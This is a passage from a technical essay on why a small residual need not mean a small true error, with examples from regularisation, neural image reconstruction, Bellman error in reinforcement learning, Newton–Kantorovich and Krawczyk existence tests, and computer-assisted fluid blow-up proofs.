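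If the data contain noise, even the true answer has a residual equal to the noise. A candidate with a much smaller residual must be fitting some of the noise. Morozov's discrepancy principle is therefore to smooth as much as possible while keeping the residual at or below τδ, where δ is the noise level and τ is slightly above 1.

Suppose that the initial temperature consists of waves with heights 1, 0.5 and 0.2 at frequencies 1, 2 and 3. After one unit of time, we measure the first five waves, each with an error of 0.001, so the noise has size 0.0022. We then reconstruct the initial temperature from the first N measured waves:

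| Waves kept | Residual | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0103 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.0017 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 8,900 |
| 5 | 0 | 72 million |

With τ = 1.1, the principle allows a residual of 0.0025 and stops at two waves, the best choice in the table. Most of the remaining error comes from the missing third wave. That wave adds only 0.000025 to the data, a fortieth of the measurement error, so this measurement cannot determine its height.

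The principle depends on a good estimate of the noise, though overestimating it is much less dangerous here than underestimating it. If we assumed half the actual noise, we would keep four waves and get an error of 8,900. If we assumed five times the actual noise, we would keep one wave and get an error of 0.54.

The L-curve criterion minimises the product of the residual and the size of the solution, so it needs no noise estimate. When choosing among one to four waves, it also selects two, but if five are allowed it selects five, because the residual and therefore the product are then zero. This is the bad case in Bakushinskii's theorem, because the noise consists of five smooth waves and the noisy data are exactly what some other initial temperature would have produced.

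### False details in reconstructed images

Many imaging systems now use neural networks to fill in details that the measurements don't determine. The networks' prior assumptions come from training images instead of an explicit limit on slopes. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) studies when such networks add realistic but false details or remove real ones.

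Given a set of realistic images, the feasible set of a measurement contains every one of those images that could have produced the measurement, allowing for noise. The diameter of the feasible set is the largest distance between any two images in it. The worst-case kernel size is the largest such diameter over all possible measurements.

For the measurement x + y = 2, suppose that (1, 1) and (5, −3) are the only realistic answers. The feasible set has diameter 5.66, and any single answer is at least 2.83 from one of them. Only the midpoint (3, −1) is that close to both, and it is not realistic. Gottschling and others had already proved the general version, that no method can have a worst-case error below half the worst-case kernel size. A method whose reconstructions are always realistic and match the measurements to within the noise never has an error above the full kernel size.

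Another earlier result was that a method can transfer a detail from one image to another if it is very accurate on the image with the detail and the detail barely affects the measurements. Iagaru and colleagues extend this to a necessary and sufficient condition. Let x be the true image and x′ the same image with a false detail. Again, the method must produce realistic images that match the measurements. It then puts the detail into x, for a given range of noise, exactly when two things hold:

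- for at least one of the measurements in question, it returns x′ exactly;
- for all of them, its output is within a distance η of x′, where η is at most half the size of the detail.

When two images x and x′ could both have produced the same measurements, a method that reconstructs x′ from them will be wrong if the true image is x. If a reconstruction fits the measurements to within the noise level, any detail it invents would change the measurements by at most twice that level. The same limit applies to details it wrongly removes, as when it shows healthy tissue in place of a cyst.

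Another theorem shows that such errors are unavoidable. If a method returns a single realistic image that matches the measurements, some image in the feasible set is at least half the set's diameter away from it. If that image is the true one, the reconstruction contains a false detail or lacks a real one. The same is true of a method that returns realistic images and whose output hardly changes under noise, so training a network to ignore noise does not prevent these errors.

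### Estimating the unavoidable error without the true image

A program can estimate half the diameter of the feasible set from a collection of realistic images. It simulates the measurement of each image, keeps the images whose simulated measurement matches the actual one to within the noise, and finds the two kept images that are farthest apart. Any method's reconstruction is at least half that distance from one of these two images, so its error is at least that large if that image is the true one.

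With more images, the estimate rises towards the true value, provided that the sampling can reach every part of the realistic set. It never exceeds that value, so a large estimate proves that the measurement is ambiguous, but a small one may only mean that the collection lacks the right images. If no image matches, the method gives no estimate.

Iagaru and colleagues first tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, reduced from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. They trained the same kind of network at three noise levels, each time leaving out the digits 1, 3 and 4. Without noise, no two images in the collection had the same reduced version, so the estimated worst-case kernel size was zero. The network produced no false digits in the first 100 test images, and it reconstructed even the digits left out of training almost perfectly.

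False digits appeared at noise levels of 0.3 and 0.6, and were more frequent and worse at 0.6. The closest small images were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of this size could make one digit's measurement match another's. In one case, the network turned a 4 into a 9 that matched the measurement to within the noise, so a residual check would have accepted it. The network's training data contained no 4s, but neither did the noise-free network's.

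In an MRI experiment, researchers used more than 16,500 brain images and simulated a scan eight times faster than normal, which records only some of the wave components of the image. An automatic search for pairs of images with nearly the same measurements failed because no two brains in the collection were similar enough. The researchers then took details from one scan, removed the part that would affect the measurements, and pasted the rest into another scan. Blood vessels and a pineal cyst still looked realistic, and the network's reconstructions did not show them. A larger mass affected the measurements noticeably, and removing the part that did so changed its appearance, so a method that matches the measurements could not have invented the original mass.

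In one example with a pasted anomaly, researchers repeated the reconstruction with different noise. Each new result differed from the first by at most about 1 percent of its distance from the assumed true scan. Repeating the reconstruction to test its reliability would therefore have reproduced the same omission.

They also replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, with someone else's in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that passed their checks. For each pair, the larger of the network's two errors was usually more than half the distance between the two scans, but of the same order of magnitude. These pairs are weaker evidence than the digits because the experiment assumes that the altered brains are realistic.

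The satellite test sharpened images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. The collection had only 179 image pairs, so these were cut into small patches, giving more than 160,000 cases. In many of them, the error was close to the lower limit of half the diameter. This suggests that the network, a diffusion model (a model that generates images by removing noise step by step), produced a blurred image near the middle of the feasible set. However, the estimate of this limit treats each patch separately. Farmland may match the measurement for a patch in the middle of a forest, even though the surroundings make farmland unlikely there.

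### Clinical findings

Iagaru and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which Hakim and others tested Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method for faster MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of the accelerated sequences, and as good as or better than the standard scan in 95.7 percent. But the accelerated sequences showed the boundaries of some structures, including the hippocampus and brainstem, less clearly. New artifacts appeared in 84.8 percent of the accelerated sequences, and existing ones were more pronounced in 27.3 percent.

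An artifact is any feature produced by the imaging process, so the 84.8 percent is not a rate of invented lesions or false diagnoses. In two patients, though, new artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other scans of the same patients, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there. They could rule out lesions because they contained information that the accelerated scans lacked.

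### What learned priors can still do

Defenders of learned reconstruction can reply that the worst case is a poor guide to typical images. Faces and brains have much regular structure, and a network that has learned it can often recover real details that a smoothness assumption would blur. The results on noise-free digits support this reply. The reconstruction was nearly perfect even though the image had more than five times as many pixels as the measurement. According to the theory, it succeeded because knowing what digits look like had reduced each feasible set to a single image.

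Better priors can also help when the measurements leave more of the image undetermined. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models that alternate between making an image more realistic and reducing its residual. The first step can introduce false details, and the second may leave them in place if they don't change the residual. Jin and colleagues changed only the first step, making it less sensitive to small changes in the current image.

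One test used photographs of faces with about a quarter of the image hidden. The hidden pixels do not affect the residual. Excluding ties, human judges preferred the new method in 91.9 percent of cases when they could not see the original photograph and in 91.1 percent when they could. The judges were comparing two methods, so the preferred face could still have been wrong. In a second test, on blurred photographs of many kinds, most comparisons were closer and ties were common.

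The theorems of Iagaru and colleagues rule out a method that gives one realistic answer, matches the measurements and is close to the truth for every image in a large feasible set. A method can still be accurate on most images, because the theorems do not depend on how common each image is. Suppose one scan in a thousand contains a cyst that the measurements cannot reveal. A network that always shows healthy tissue is then right 999 times out of 1,000 but misses every cyst.

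A method may instead return several different reconstructions, some with the cyst and some without. The feasible set would be just as large, but the radiologist would know that the scan did not determine whether there is a cyst. Shrinking the set requires less noise, more measurements, or reliable knowledge that rules out some of the images.

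## Bellman error and value error in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to the next state. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Reinforcement learning often has to work from logs of past decisions. Like a scan that records too little to determine the whole image, such a log can be incomplete, because it shows only what happened after the choices actually made.

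The value of a state under a given policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37 percent of its size, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

Usually nobody knows the true values V, but they must satisfy an equation that Richard Bellman published in the 1950s:

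V(s) = average of [r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and the average covers everything that can happen in one step from s. Researchers call the residual of an estimate v the Bellman error:

ε(s) = v(s) − average of [r + γv(s′)]

The true error is the value error, Δ(s) = v(s) − V(s).

### How the two errors are related

Replace v with V + Δ in the formula for the Bellman error. The terms with V and r cancel, because V satisfies the equation, and what remains is

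ε(s) = Δ(s) − γ × average of Δ(s′).

The Bellman error at a state is the value error there minus γ times the expected value error at the next state. Let E be the largest Bellman error in absolute value and D the largest value error. The formula shows that E is at most D + γD. Moving the last term to the other side shows that D is at most E + γD. Together:

E/(1 + γ) ≤ D ≤ E/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a largest Bellman error of 1, the largest value error lies between about 0.5 and 100. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves the same bounds for averages over the states that the policy visits and shows that both limits are attainable. An estimate that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1 at every state. The Bellman errors also have size 1 at the lower limit, when an agent alternates between two states and the estimate is 0.503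 too high in one and 0.503 too low in the other.

This is the two-sided bound for linear systems again, with a condition number of up to 199. As in the leaking rod, the residual only weakly controls a constant shift in the values. Shifting the true values by c produces a Bellman error of only (1 − γ)c, so the residual becomes less informative as γ approaches 1 and the agent looks further ahead. The stability constant is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

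Applying the formula again at each later state gives an exact expression for the value error:

Δ(s) = average of [ε(s) + γε(s′) + γ²ε(s″) + …]

The sum is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + … = 100 for the constant shift and 1 − 0.99 + 0.98 − … ≈ 0.5 for the alternating errors. So the signs of the Bellman errors account for the entire range between the two limits, but programs usually square the errors before averaging them, which discards the signs.

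### How a biased estimate looks accurate

Fujimoto and colleagues compare two value estimates that are both wrong by exactly 1 in every state, with a discount factor of 0.99. The first is always too high, and its Bellman error is 0.01. The second is too high or too low at random. Its Bellman error is 0.01 when the errors at a state and its successor have the same sign and 1.99 when they have opposite signs, so the average is 1. The second estimate therefore has 100 times the Bellman error of the first, although the two are equally accurate. A less accurate estimate can even have the lower Bellman error. If the first estimate were 50 too high in every state, its Bellman error would be 0.5, half that of the second, although its value error would be 50 times as large.

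These comparisons assume that we know the Bellman error at every state. When data are missing, the Bellman error can be zero at every state we check while the value error is arbitrarily large. In an example from Fujimoto and colleagues, there are two states and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. State 1 leads to state 2, the data contain only this step, and the discount factor is 0.99. The estimates v(1) = 100 and v(2) = 100/0.99, or about 101.01, give a Bellman error of 100 − 0.99 × 101.01 = 0 at state 1, but the value error there is 100. Any other nonzero number could replace 100, so infinitely many wrong estimates fit the data perfectly. Conversely, v(1) = 0 and v(2) = −101.01 give a Bellman error of 100 at state 1, where the estimate is exactly right.

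If state 2 leads back to itself, the missing step would have had a Bellman error of only 1.01 in the first case. That would have shown that something was wrong, but not how wrong. The same failure can happen whenever the policy can reach a situation that is missing from the data. Such gaps in coverage are hard to avoid when the data are off-policy, meaning that they come from a different policy than the one we want to evaluate.

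### The 2022 experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated bodies that learn to move, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. For each body, they tried to estimate the values of a fully trained expert policy from a million recorded steps. Some datasets came from the expert and others from noisy versions of it. At noise level 0.1, for example, one action in ten was random and the rest had a little noise added. The simulator is deterministic, so they could compute the Bellman error exactly. They could also measure the true value of a state by resetting the simulator to it and running the expert for 1,000 steps.

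They compared two main ways of training a network. Bellman residual minimization reduces the squared Bellman error directly, by adjusting the predictions for both the current state and the next one. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the prediction for the next state fixed while it adjusts the one for the current state, and updates the fixed prediction as training proceeds. At noise level 0.1, the results were:

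| Body | Squared Bellman error, direct minimization | Squared Bellman error, fitted evaluation | Value error, direct minimization | Value error, fitted evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 | 1,376 | 36% | 13% |
| Hopper | 3.5 | 18 | 47% | 3% |
| Walker2d | 2.1 | 89 | 37% | 4% |
| Ant | 5.4 | 838 | 81% | 11% |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 138 | 69% | 3% |

The value errors are percentages of the expert's average true value. In every row, the method with the much lower Bellman error is less accurate. On the expert's own data, direct minimization had the lower Bellman error for every body except Hopper, and fitted evaluation was at least as accurate for all five when errors are rounded to the nearest percent. But the two methods' value errors differed by at most 7 percentage points on that data, much less than in the table.

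More noise made the Bellman error more misleading. At noise level 0.5, direct minimization on Humanoid reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, so a typical Bellman error was below 0.3. The value error was 63 percent of the average true value, which was at least 389 for every body. The value error was therefore more than 800 times the typical Bellman error. The bound would have limited this ratio to 100 if the data had covered everything the expert does. On the noisiest datasets, direct minimization converged to the same value for the expert as for a policy with a tenth of its training.

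To separate cancellation from missing data, Fujimoto and colleagues also trained on a single complete run of the expert, which contains every relevant step. They added a third method, Monte Carlo estimation, which fits the network to the rewards that the agent collected. For HalfCheetah, the methods' order by Bellman error was the reverse of their order by value error, as it was for Hopper. The average Bellman errors were 0.41 for direct minimization, 0.76 for fitted evaluation and 2.76 for Monte Carlo, and the value errors were 23.4, 8.9 and 2.75, respectively. For Ant, both errors gave the same order. Across the five bodies, the value error was 38 to 77 times the Bellman error for direct minimization, and 0.7 to 1.5 times for Monte Carlo.

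Fitted evaluation did better because of how it changes the estimate. If it could replace v(s) with the average of r + γv(s′) at every state, each round would multiply the largest value error by at most γ. With incomplete data, it relies on the network's predictions for the missing states, and it improves the estimate if those predictions are accurate enough. Direct minimization can instead remove a discrepancy by changing the prediction itself, as in the two-state example. Fitted evaluation's loss is no better than the Bellman error at indicating which estimate is accurate.

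However, several runs of fitted evaluation diverged on HalfCheetah at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2, and Fujimoto and colleagues left them out of the averages. Repeated fitting on off-policy data can also settle on arbitrarily inaccurate values, even when the network can represent nearly correct ones. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) tries to address this known problem by reweighting the data to resemble what the policy under evaluation would encounter. This depends on estimating the weights well.

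Fujimoto and colleagues found that the Bellman error can sometimes indicate the value error. Among networks trained to minimize the Bellman error directly, the correlation between the two on the expert's own data was between 0.74 and 0.99, depending on the body. One likely reason is that networks trained by the same method tend to have similar biases, so cancellation affects them all alike. On data with noise level 0.1, the same networks showed negative correlations, from −0.46 to −0.83, so a lower Bellman error went with a higher value error.

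### When the next step is random

These experiments avoided another problem, which arises when transitions are random, because their simulator was deterministic. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 200, with no immediate reward. With γ = 0.99, its true value is 99. Each logged transition records only one outcome, so checking the true value against it gives a discrepancy of either 99 or −99. The discrepancies average zero, as they should, but their squares average 9,801. A program that minimizes the average square can lower it by wrongly predicting the same value for both next states.

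*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the excess is always the variance of r + γv(s′), averaged over the data. Two independent outcomes from the same state would solve the problem, because the product of their discrepancies averages to the squared Bellman error. In the example, the product is equally likely to be 9,801 or −9,801, so its average is zero. A simulator can supply a second outcome, but a log usually cannot. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that estimating the Bellman error without a second outcome requires further assumptions.

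Sometimes the Bellman error can't be determined even from unlimited data. If the agent sees only some features of each state, two environments can produce identical streams of features and rewards but have different Bellman errors. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) recounts this result from a textbook by Sutton and Barto and proposes a variant, the Bellman risk, which is a different quantity but can be measured because it depends only on what the agent observes.

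### Choosing among trained agents

Zitovsky and colleagues wrote the most direct defence of the Bellman error. They wanted to pick the best of many trained agents using only logged data, for settings such as health care where trying out a bad agent would be dangerous. Here the policy is no longer given. The networks estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The Bellman equation for Q contains the value of the best next action.

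Because outcomes are random, they train a second network to predict r plus γ times the best next value. The network learns the average of this quantity over the possible outcomes, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. They then compare this average with the original estimate on held-out data.

They tested the method on four Atari games, with up to 100 candidate networks for each dataset. A score of 0 percent means choosing the five worst candidates and 100 percent the five best:

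| Selection method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman error with second network | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Uncorrected squared discrepancy | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

The scores for fitted evaluation come from one dataset per game, and the other scores come from three. Even so, the corrected Bellman error was clearly useful here. This is compatible with the earlier results, because all the candidates here came from variants of one training algorithm, whereas the reversed rankings of 2022 came from comparing different algorithms.

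The theory behind the method also requires the data to include every combination of state and action. If each combination makes up at least a share ψ of the data, the root-mean-square value error is at most the root-mean-square Bellman error divided by (1 − γ)√ψ. With 10,000 equally common combinations and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10,000 times the Bellman error. If one combination is missing, ψ is zero and there is no bound.

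Zitovsky and colleagues add that at least some candidates must have a low Bellman error. Among the candidates with high Bellman errors in a small test problem, the best earned a return of 0.953, but the one with the lowest Bellman error earned only 0.185. The method also required a lot of computing time, almost a week on six graphics processors for each Atari dataset.

### Good decisions from inaccurate values

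An agent can choose well even when its values are wrong. If it overestimates every action's value by 100, it still ranks the actions correctly. The Bellman error barely reflects this constant shift, but the shift is harmless if the agent only needs to choose actions.

A small Bellman error is much better evidence that an agent will lose little by acting on inaccurate values than the value error it guarantees. Suppose that the Bellman errors for all states and actions have a Euclidean norm of 1, and that γ = 0.99. The value error can then be as large as 100. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a 1994 bound by Singh and Yee on the agent's loss of 2γ/(1 − γ) times the value error, which is 19,800 here. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (Lee and Yang, 2026) bounds the loss directly from the Bellman error, and that bound is only 198.

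Lee and Yang also defend minimizing the Bellman error as a training method. When the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, the usual iterative method may never converge. They prove that a suitable form of gradient descent on the Bellman error approaches points where no small change reduces the error to first order, although such a point may not be the best one. If each state and action has its own stored value, the only such point is the correct solution, but the usual method reaches it faster.

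Their analysis assumes that the program has the probabilities of all next states, so it does not address the objections about missing data. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016) had earlier found, in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, that maximizing the expected reward directly is a much better way to find a policy than minimizing the residual.

### Several solutions in continuous problems

With finitely many states and γ below 1, zero Bellman error everywhere guarantees the correct values. In continuous problems, even this can fail. Suppose that a cart is at position x, we control its velocity u, and the cost per unit of time is x² + u². Costs take the place of rewards, so we want the lowest total, and we try the form V = px². The continuous-time Bellman equation is

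0 = minimum over u of [x² + u² + 2pxu].

The minimum is at u = −px, which leaves x² − p²x² = 0, so p can be 1 or −1. With p = 1, the cart returns to the centre, but with p = −1, it speeds away forever and its supposed total cost is negative, which is impossible. Both solutions have zero residual at every position. The earlier proof does not apply because it requires the value error to have a maximum, and here the difference between the solutions, 2x², grows without limit. Discounting does not remove the second solution.

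*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) shows that, for a broad class of linear systems with n state variables, the Bellman equation has at least as many solutions as there are ways to choose n items from 2n, which is 184,756 for n = 10. Only one of them keeps the system stable. The paper also shows that training can converge to an unstable solution, and it prevents this by using a network that can represent only positive costs. This restriction singles out the right solution, as the extra condition did for the heater on the rod.

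### Bellman residuals in language models

Language models avoid the problem of random next steps. A model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and adding the token determines the next state with certainty. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use this to train models on mathematics problems, with a single residual for each complete response y to a prompt x:

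V(x) + log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − r(y)/β

Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to response y, and r(y) is its reward. The number β controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model, and V(x) is an estimate for the prompt, computed from the trained model's own outputs. If the residual is zero for every possible response, the trained model is the one that best maximizes reward minus this penalty. But the residual can be checked only on sampled responses, so the guarantee of Yuan and colleagues includes a coverage factor, which grows as the trained model's responses become less like those in the data.

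A model with seven billion parameters, trained this way with four responses per problem, solved 30.5 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. It solved 28.9 percent when trained instead with GRPO, a widely used method that compares the rewards of several responses. The theory allows data from any source with adequate coverage, but each batch in these experiments came from the current model. This is close to the on-policy case, where Fujimoto and colleagues had also found that the Bellman error was usable as a training objective.

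Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, subtracts from each residual the average residual of the other responses to the same prompt. This cancels V(x), which is the same for all the responses, and any error they share. A shared error does not affect which response the model prefers. Li also keeps a small weight on the original residual to stop the estimates from drifting. In a small test on an arithmetic game, the method solved 84 percent of problems within 16 attempts, 10 percentage points more than a standard method that compares rewards instead of residuals.

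## Turning a small residual into a proof that a solution is near

A bound of the form C × residual limits the distance to a solution, so it applies only if a solution exists. A linear system with an invertible matrix always has a solution, but a nonlinear equation may have none. For example, x² + 10⁻¹⁰ = 0 has a residual of only 10⁻¹⁰ at x = 0, yet it has no real solution because squares are never negative. The backward error is just as small, since changing the constant from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0 makes x = 0 an exact solution.

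A physical problem can also have a small residual but no solution. Suppose a slab of reacting material produces heat at a rate keᵘ, which rises with its temperature u, while its two faces stay at zero. A steady temperature must satisfy −u″ = keᵘ. For k = 1, there are two solutions, with peaks of 0.14 and 4.09. As k increases, they move towards each other, merge at k ≈ 3.51383 and disappear. At k = 3.514, no solution exists, but the solution from the merging point leaves a residual of at most 0.0006, compared with a heat production rate of at least 3.5 everywhere. An engineer who accepted it would predict a steady temperature for a slab that heats up without limit.

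### The Newton–Kantorovich theorem

Leonid Kantorovich published a theorem in 1948 that can prove, from quantities computed at and around a candidate, that a solution exists nearby. For an equation F(x) = 0 and a candidate x̄, it needs three numbers:

- ρ, the size of the residual F(x̄);
- β, an upper bound on the size of the inverse derivative F′(x̄)⁻¹;
- L, a bound on how fast the derivative changes, so that F′(x) and F′(y) differ by at most L times the distance between x and y.

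With one unknown, β is 1 divided by the slope at the candidate, ignoring its sign. With several unknowns, F′(x̄) is the matrix of all the slopes, and β is the stability constant of the linearised problem. The theorem states that if

β²Lρ ≤ 1/2,

then a solution exists within the distance

r = (1 − √(1 − 2β²Lρ)) / (βL)

of the candidate, provided that L is valid throughout that region. When β²Lρ is small, r is close to βρ, the familiar product of stability constant and residual. If β²Lρ is less than 1/2, replacing the minus sign before the square root with a plus sign gives a larger distance, within which there is no second solution, as long as L is valid that far out.

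With one unknown, the condition comes from a lower bound on how far F must fall. Suppose that F(x̄) = ρ is positive and that we move in the direction in which F decreases. The slope starts at 1/β or steeper and can weaken by at most L per unit of distance, so over a distance d, F falls by at least d/β − Ld²/2. This bound is largest at d = 1/(βL), where it equals 1/(2β²L). If ρ is no larger than that, F must reach zero. With more unknowns, the proof follows Newton's method, which corrects the candidate by repeatedly solving the linearised equation. The corrections shrink so fast that their total length never exceeds r.

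For the equation x² − 2 = 0, the candidate 1.4142 has square 1.99996164, so ρ = 0.00003836. The slope there is 2.8284, so β = 0.35356, and L = 2 because the slope of x² changes by 2 per unit. Then β²Lρ is about 0.0000096, far below 1/2, and r is 0.0000136. The theorem therefore proves, without using the value of √2, that a root lies within about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of 1.4142. It also proves that no other root lies within about 2.828 of 1.4142. The other root, −√2, is only 0.00003 beyond that distance.

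For x² + 10⁻¹⁰ at x = 0, the slope is zero, so no β exists and the theorem doesn't apply. Moving the candidate doesn't help. At x = a, the slope is 2a and the residual is a² + 10⁻¹⁰, so β²Lρ is

1/2 + 10⁻¹⁰/(2a²),

which exceeds 1/2 for every a.

The theorem also holds when the unknown is a function. For the slab with k = 1, we can start from the zero function. We rewrite the equation as u − G(eᵘ) = 0, where G(f) is the steady temperature that a heat supply f would produce. In the maximum norm, G has the stability constant 1/8 from the earlier rod problems. The zero function gives a heat supply of 1, which would produce a temperature of up to 1/8, so ρ = 0.125. The derivative at zero sends a small change w to w − G(w). Since G(w) is at most an eighth the size of w, β is at most 1/(1 − 1/8), or 1.143. For temperatures up to 0.2, eᵘ changes by at most e^0.2 = 1.221 per unit of u, so L = 1.221/8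 = 0.153. By the theorem, a steady temperature exists within 0.145 of zero, and its actual peak is 0.141.

| Equation and candidate | ρ | β | L | β²Lρ | What the theorem proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 2 = 0 at 1.4142 | 0.0000384 | 0.354 | 2 | 0.0000096 | a root within 0.0000136 |
| x² − 2 = 0 at 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | nothing |
| x² + 10⁻¹⁰ = 0 at 0.001 | 0.0000010001 | 500 | 2 | 0.50005 | nothing |
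| Slab, k = 1, at zero | 0.125 | 1.143 | 0.153 | 0.025 | a solution within 0.145 |
| Slab, k = 3, at zero | 0.375 | 1.6 | at least 0.68 | at least 0.66 | nothing |

Among the failures, the third row has by far the smallest residual, but it is the only one with no solution.

### Interval arithmetic and Krawczyk's test

The theorem needs upper bounds on ρ, β and L, and an ordinary computed value may be too low, like Matlab's residual of exactly zero. Interval arithmetic gives valid bounds because the program rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. With three decimals, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334]. The program adds two intervals by adding their lower ends and their upper ends, and multiplies them by taking the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends, so [−1, 2] × [3, 4] = [−4, 8]. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who uses interval arithmetic to study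 fluids, described it in a talk abstract as "transforming numerical evidence into rigorous mathematical fact" (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 2026).

Rudolf Krawczyk introduced a formula in 1969 that became a test for solutions. Let X be an interval with midpoint m, let F′(X) be an interval that contains every slope of F on X, and let Y be a nonzero number close to 1/F′(m). Compute

K(X) = m − Y × F(m) + (1 − Y × F′(X)) × (X − m).

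If K(X) lies strictly inside X, then X contains exactly one solution, and that solution lies in K(X). If K(X) and X do not overlap, X contains no solution. Any other result is inconclusive.

To see why, consider the rule g(x) = x − Y × F(x), which leaves x unchanged exactly when F(x) = 0. The interval K(X) contains g(x) for every x in X. If K(X) lies inside X, then g maps X into itself. Since g is continuous, it must leave at least one point in X unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. K(X) can be strictly inside X only if every number in 1 − Y × F′(X) is less than 1 in size. In that case g moves any two points in X closer together, so it can't leave two points unchanged.

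For x² − 2 on X = [1.4, 1.5], the midpoint is 1.45, F(1.45) = 0.1025, and the slopes lie in [2.8, 3]. With Y = 0.345, the formula gives K(X) = [1.4128, 1.4164], rounded outward. This interval lies inside X, so it contains the only root in X. Applying the test again to the smaller interval shows that the root lies in [1.414211, 1.414217].

With several unknowns, X is a box, Y is an approximate inverse of the matrix of slopes, and the 1 becomes the identity matrix. The requirement that 1 − Y × F′(X) be small also proved Rump's three-by-three matrix invertible. Y can come from ordinary, unverified arithmetic, because a bad Y can only make the test fail.

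A function has infinitely many coefficients, but a computer can enclose only finitely many of them one by one. For many differential equations, mathematicians use interval arithmetic for the coefficients of the slowly varying waves and a general inequality for all the rest. In −u″ = f, for example, fast waves in f barely affect the solution, so a crude bound on them is enough.

### What an inconclusive result means

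An inconclusive test is not evidence that no solution exists. For the slab at k = 3, two steady temperatures exist, but the zero function is too crude a starting point to prove it. The test can also be inconclusive because the box is too wide. On [0, 3], the slopes of x² − 2 range from 0 to 6, and with Y = 1/3, Krawczyk's formula gives about [−0.08, 2.92], which extends outside the box even though the box contains exactly one root. Splitting the box resolves this case. On [0, 1], x² − 2 lies between −2 and −1, and on [2, 3] it lies between 2 and 7, so neither part contains a root. The remaining part, [1, 2], passes the test.

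Sometimes the residual, the slope and L at the candidate are not enough to determine whether a root is nearby. At x = 0, x² + 10⁻¹⁰ and x² − 10⁻¹⁰ have residuals of the same size, the same slope and the same L, but the first has no real root and the second has two, at ±0.00001. A test that uses only those three numbers must give both the same result, so it cannot accept the second without wrongly accepting the first. Tests over an interval can distinguish them. On [−1, 1], x² lies in [0, 1], so x² + 10⁻¹⁰ is at least 10⁻¹⁰ and has no root there. For x² − 10⁻¹⁰, the box from 0.000005 to 0.00002 passes Krawczyk's test, so it contains a root.

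The equation x² = 0 has a root, but no box with that root in its interior can pass the test. If a box did pass, it would still pass after a small enough positive constant was added to x², because tiny changes don't break strict containment. The test would then have proved the existence of a root that does not exist. Solutions about to merge and vanish, like those of the slab near k = 3.51383, cause the same difficulty.

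### Turning a blow-up into a steady state

Mathematicians have used these ideas on one of the best-known questions about fluids, which is whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up. These equations describe an incompressible fluid without friction. A flow "blows up" if it starts smooth but its velocity gradients become infinite after a finite time. No simulation can compute an infinite value, so a proof by computer needs a way to make the problem finite.

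Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *High precision PINNs in unbounded domains*, illustrate the usual approach with the equation u′ = u². If u starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Multiplied by the remaining time, 1 − t, it is always 1. For a fluid, we must also magnify space. A self-similar blow-up at time T has the form

u(x, t) = (T − t)^(−α) × U(x/(T − t)^β),

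where the exponents α and β set how fast the flow grows and shrinks. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the theorem above.) The profile U is finite and smooth. In a rescaled time that runs ever faster relative to ordinary time as T approaches, the blow-up is infinitely far away and the profile is a steady state. A computer can look for this steady state by making the residual of the rescaled equations small.

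### Chen and Hou's proof

In 2022, Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou announced the first proof of this kind for smooth Euler flow. The fluid is inside a cylinder, whose wall helps to confine the singularity. Hou and Guo Luo had found convincing numerical evidence for this blow-up in 2014, as Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations* recounts. *Analytic Finite-Rank Corrections for Singularly Weighted Estimates in a Computer-Assisted Proof* (Chen and Hou, 2026) reviews how Chen and Hou turned such evidence into a proof.

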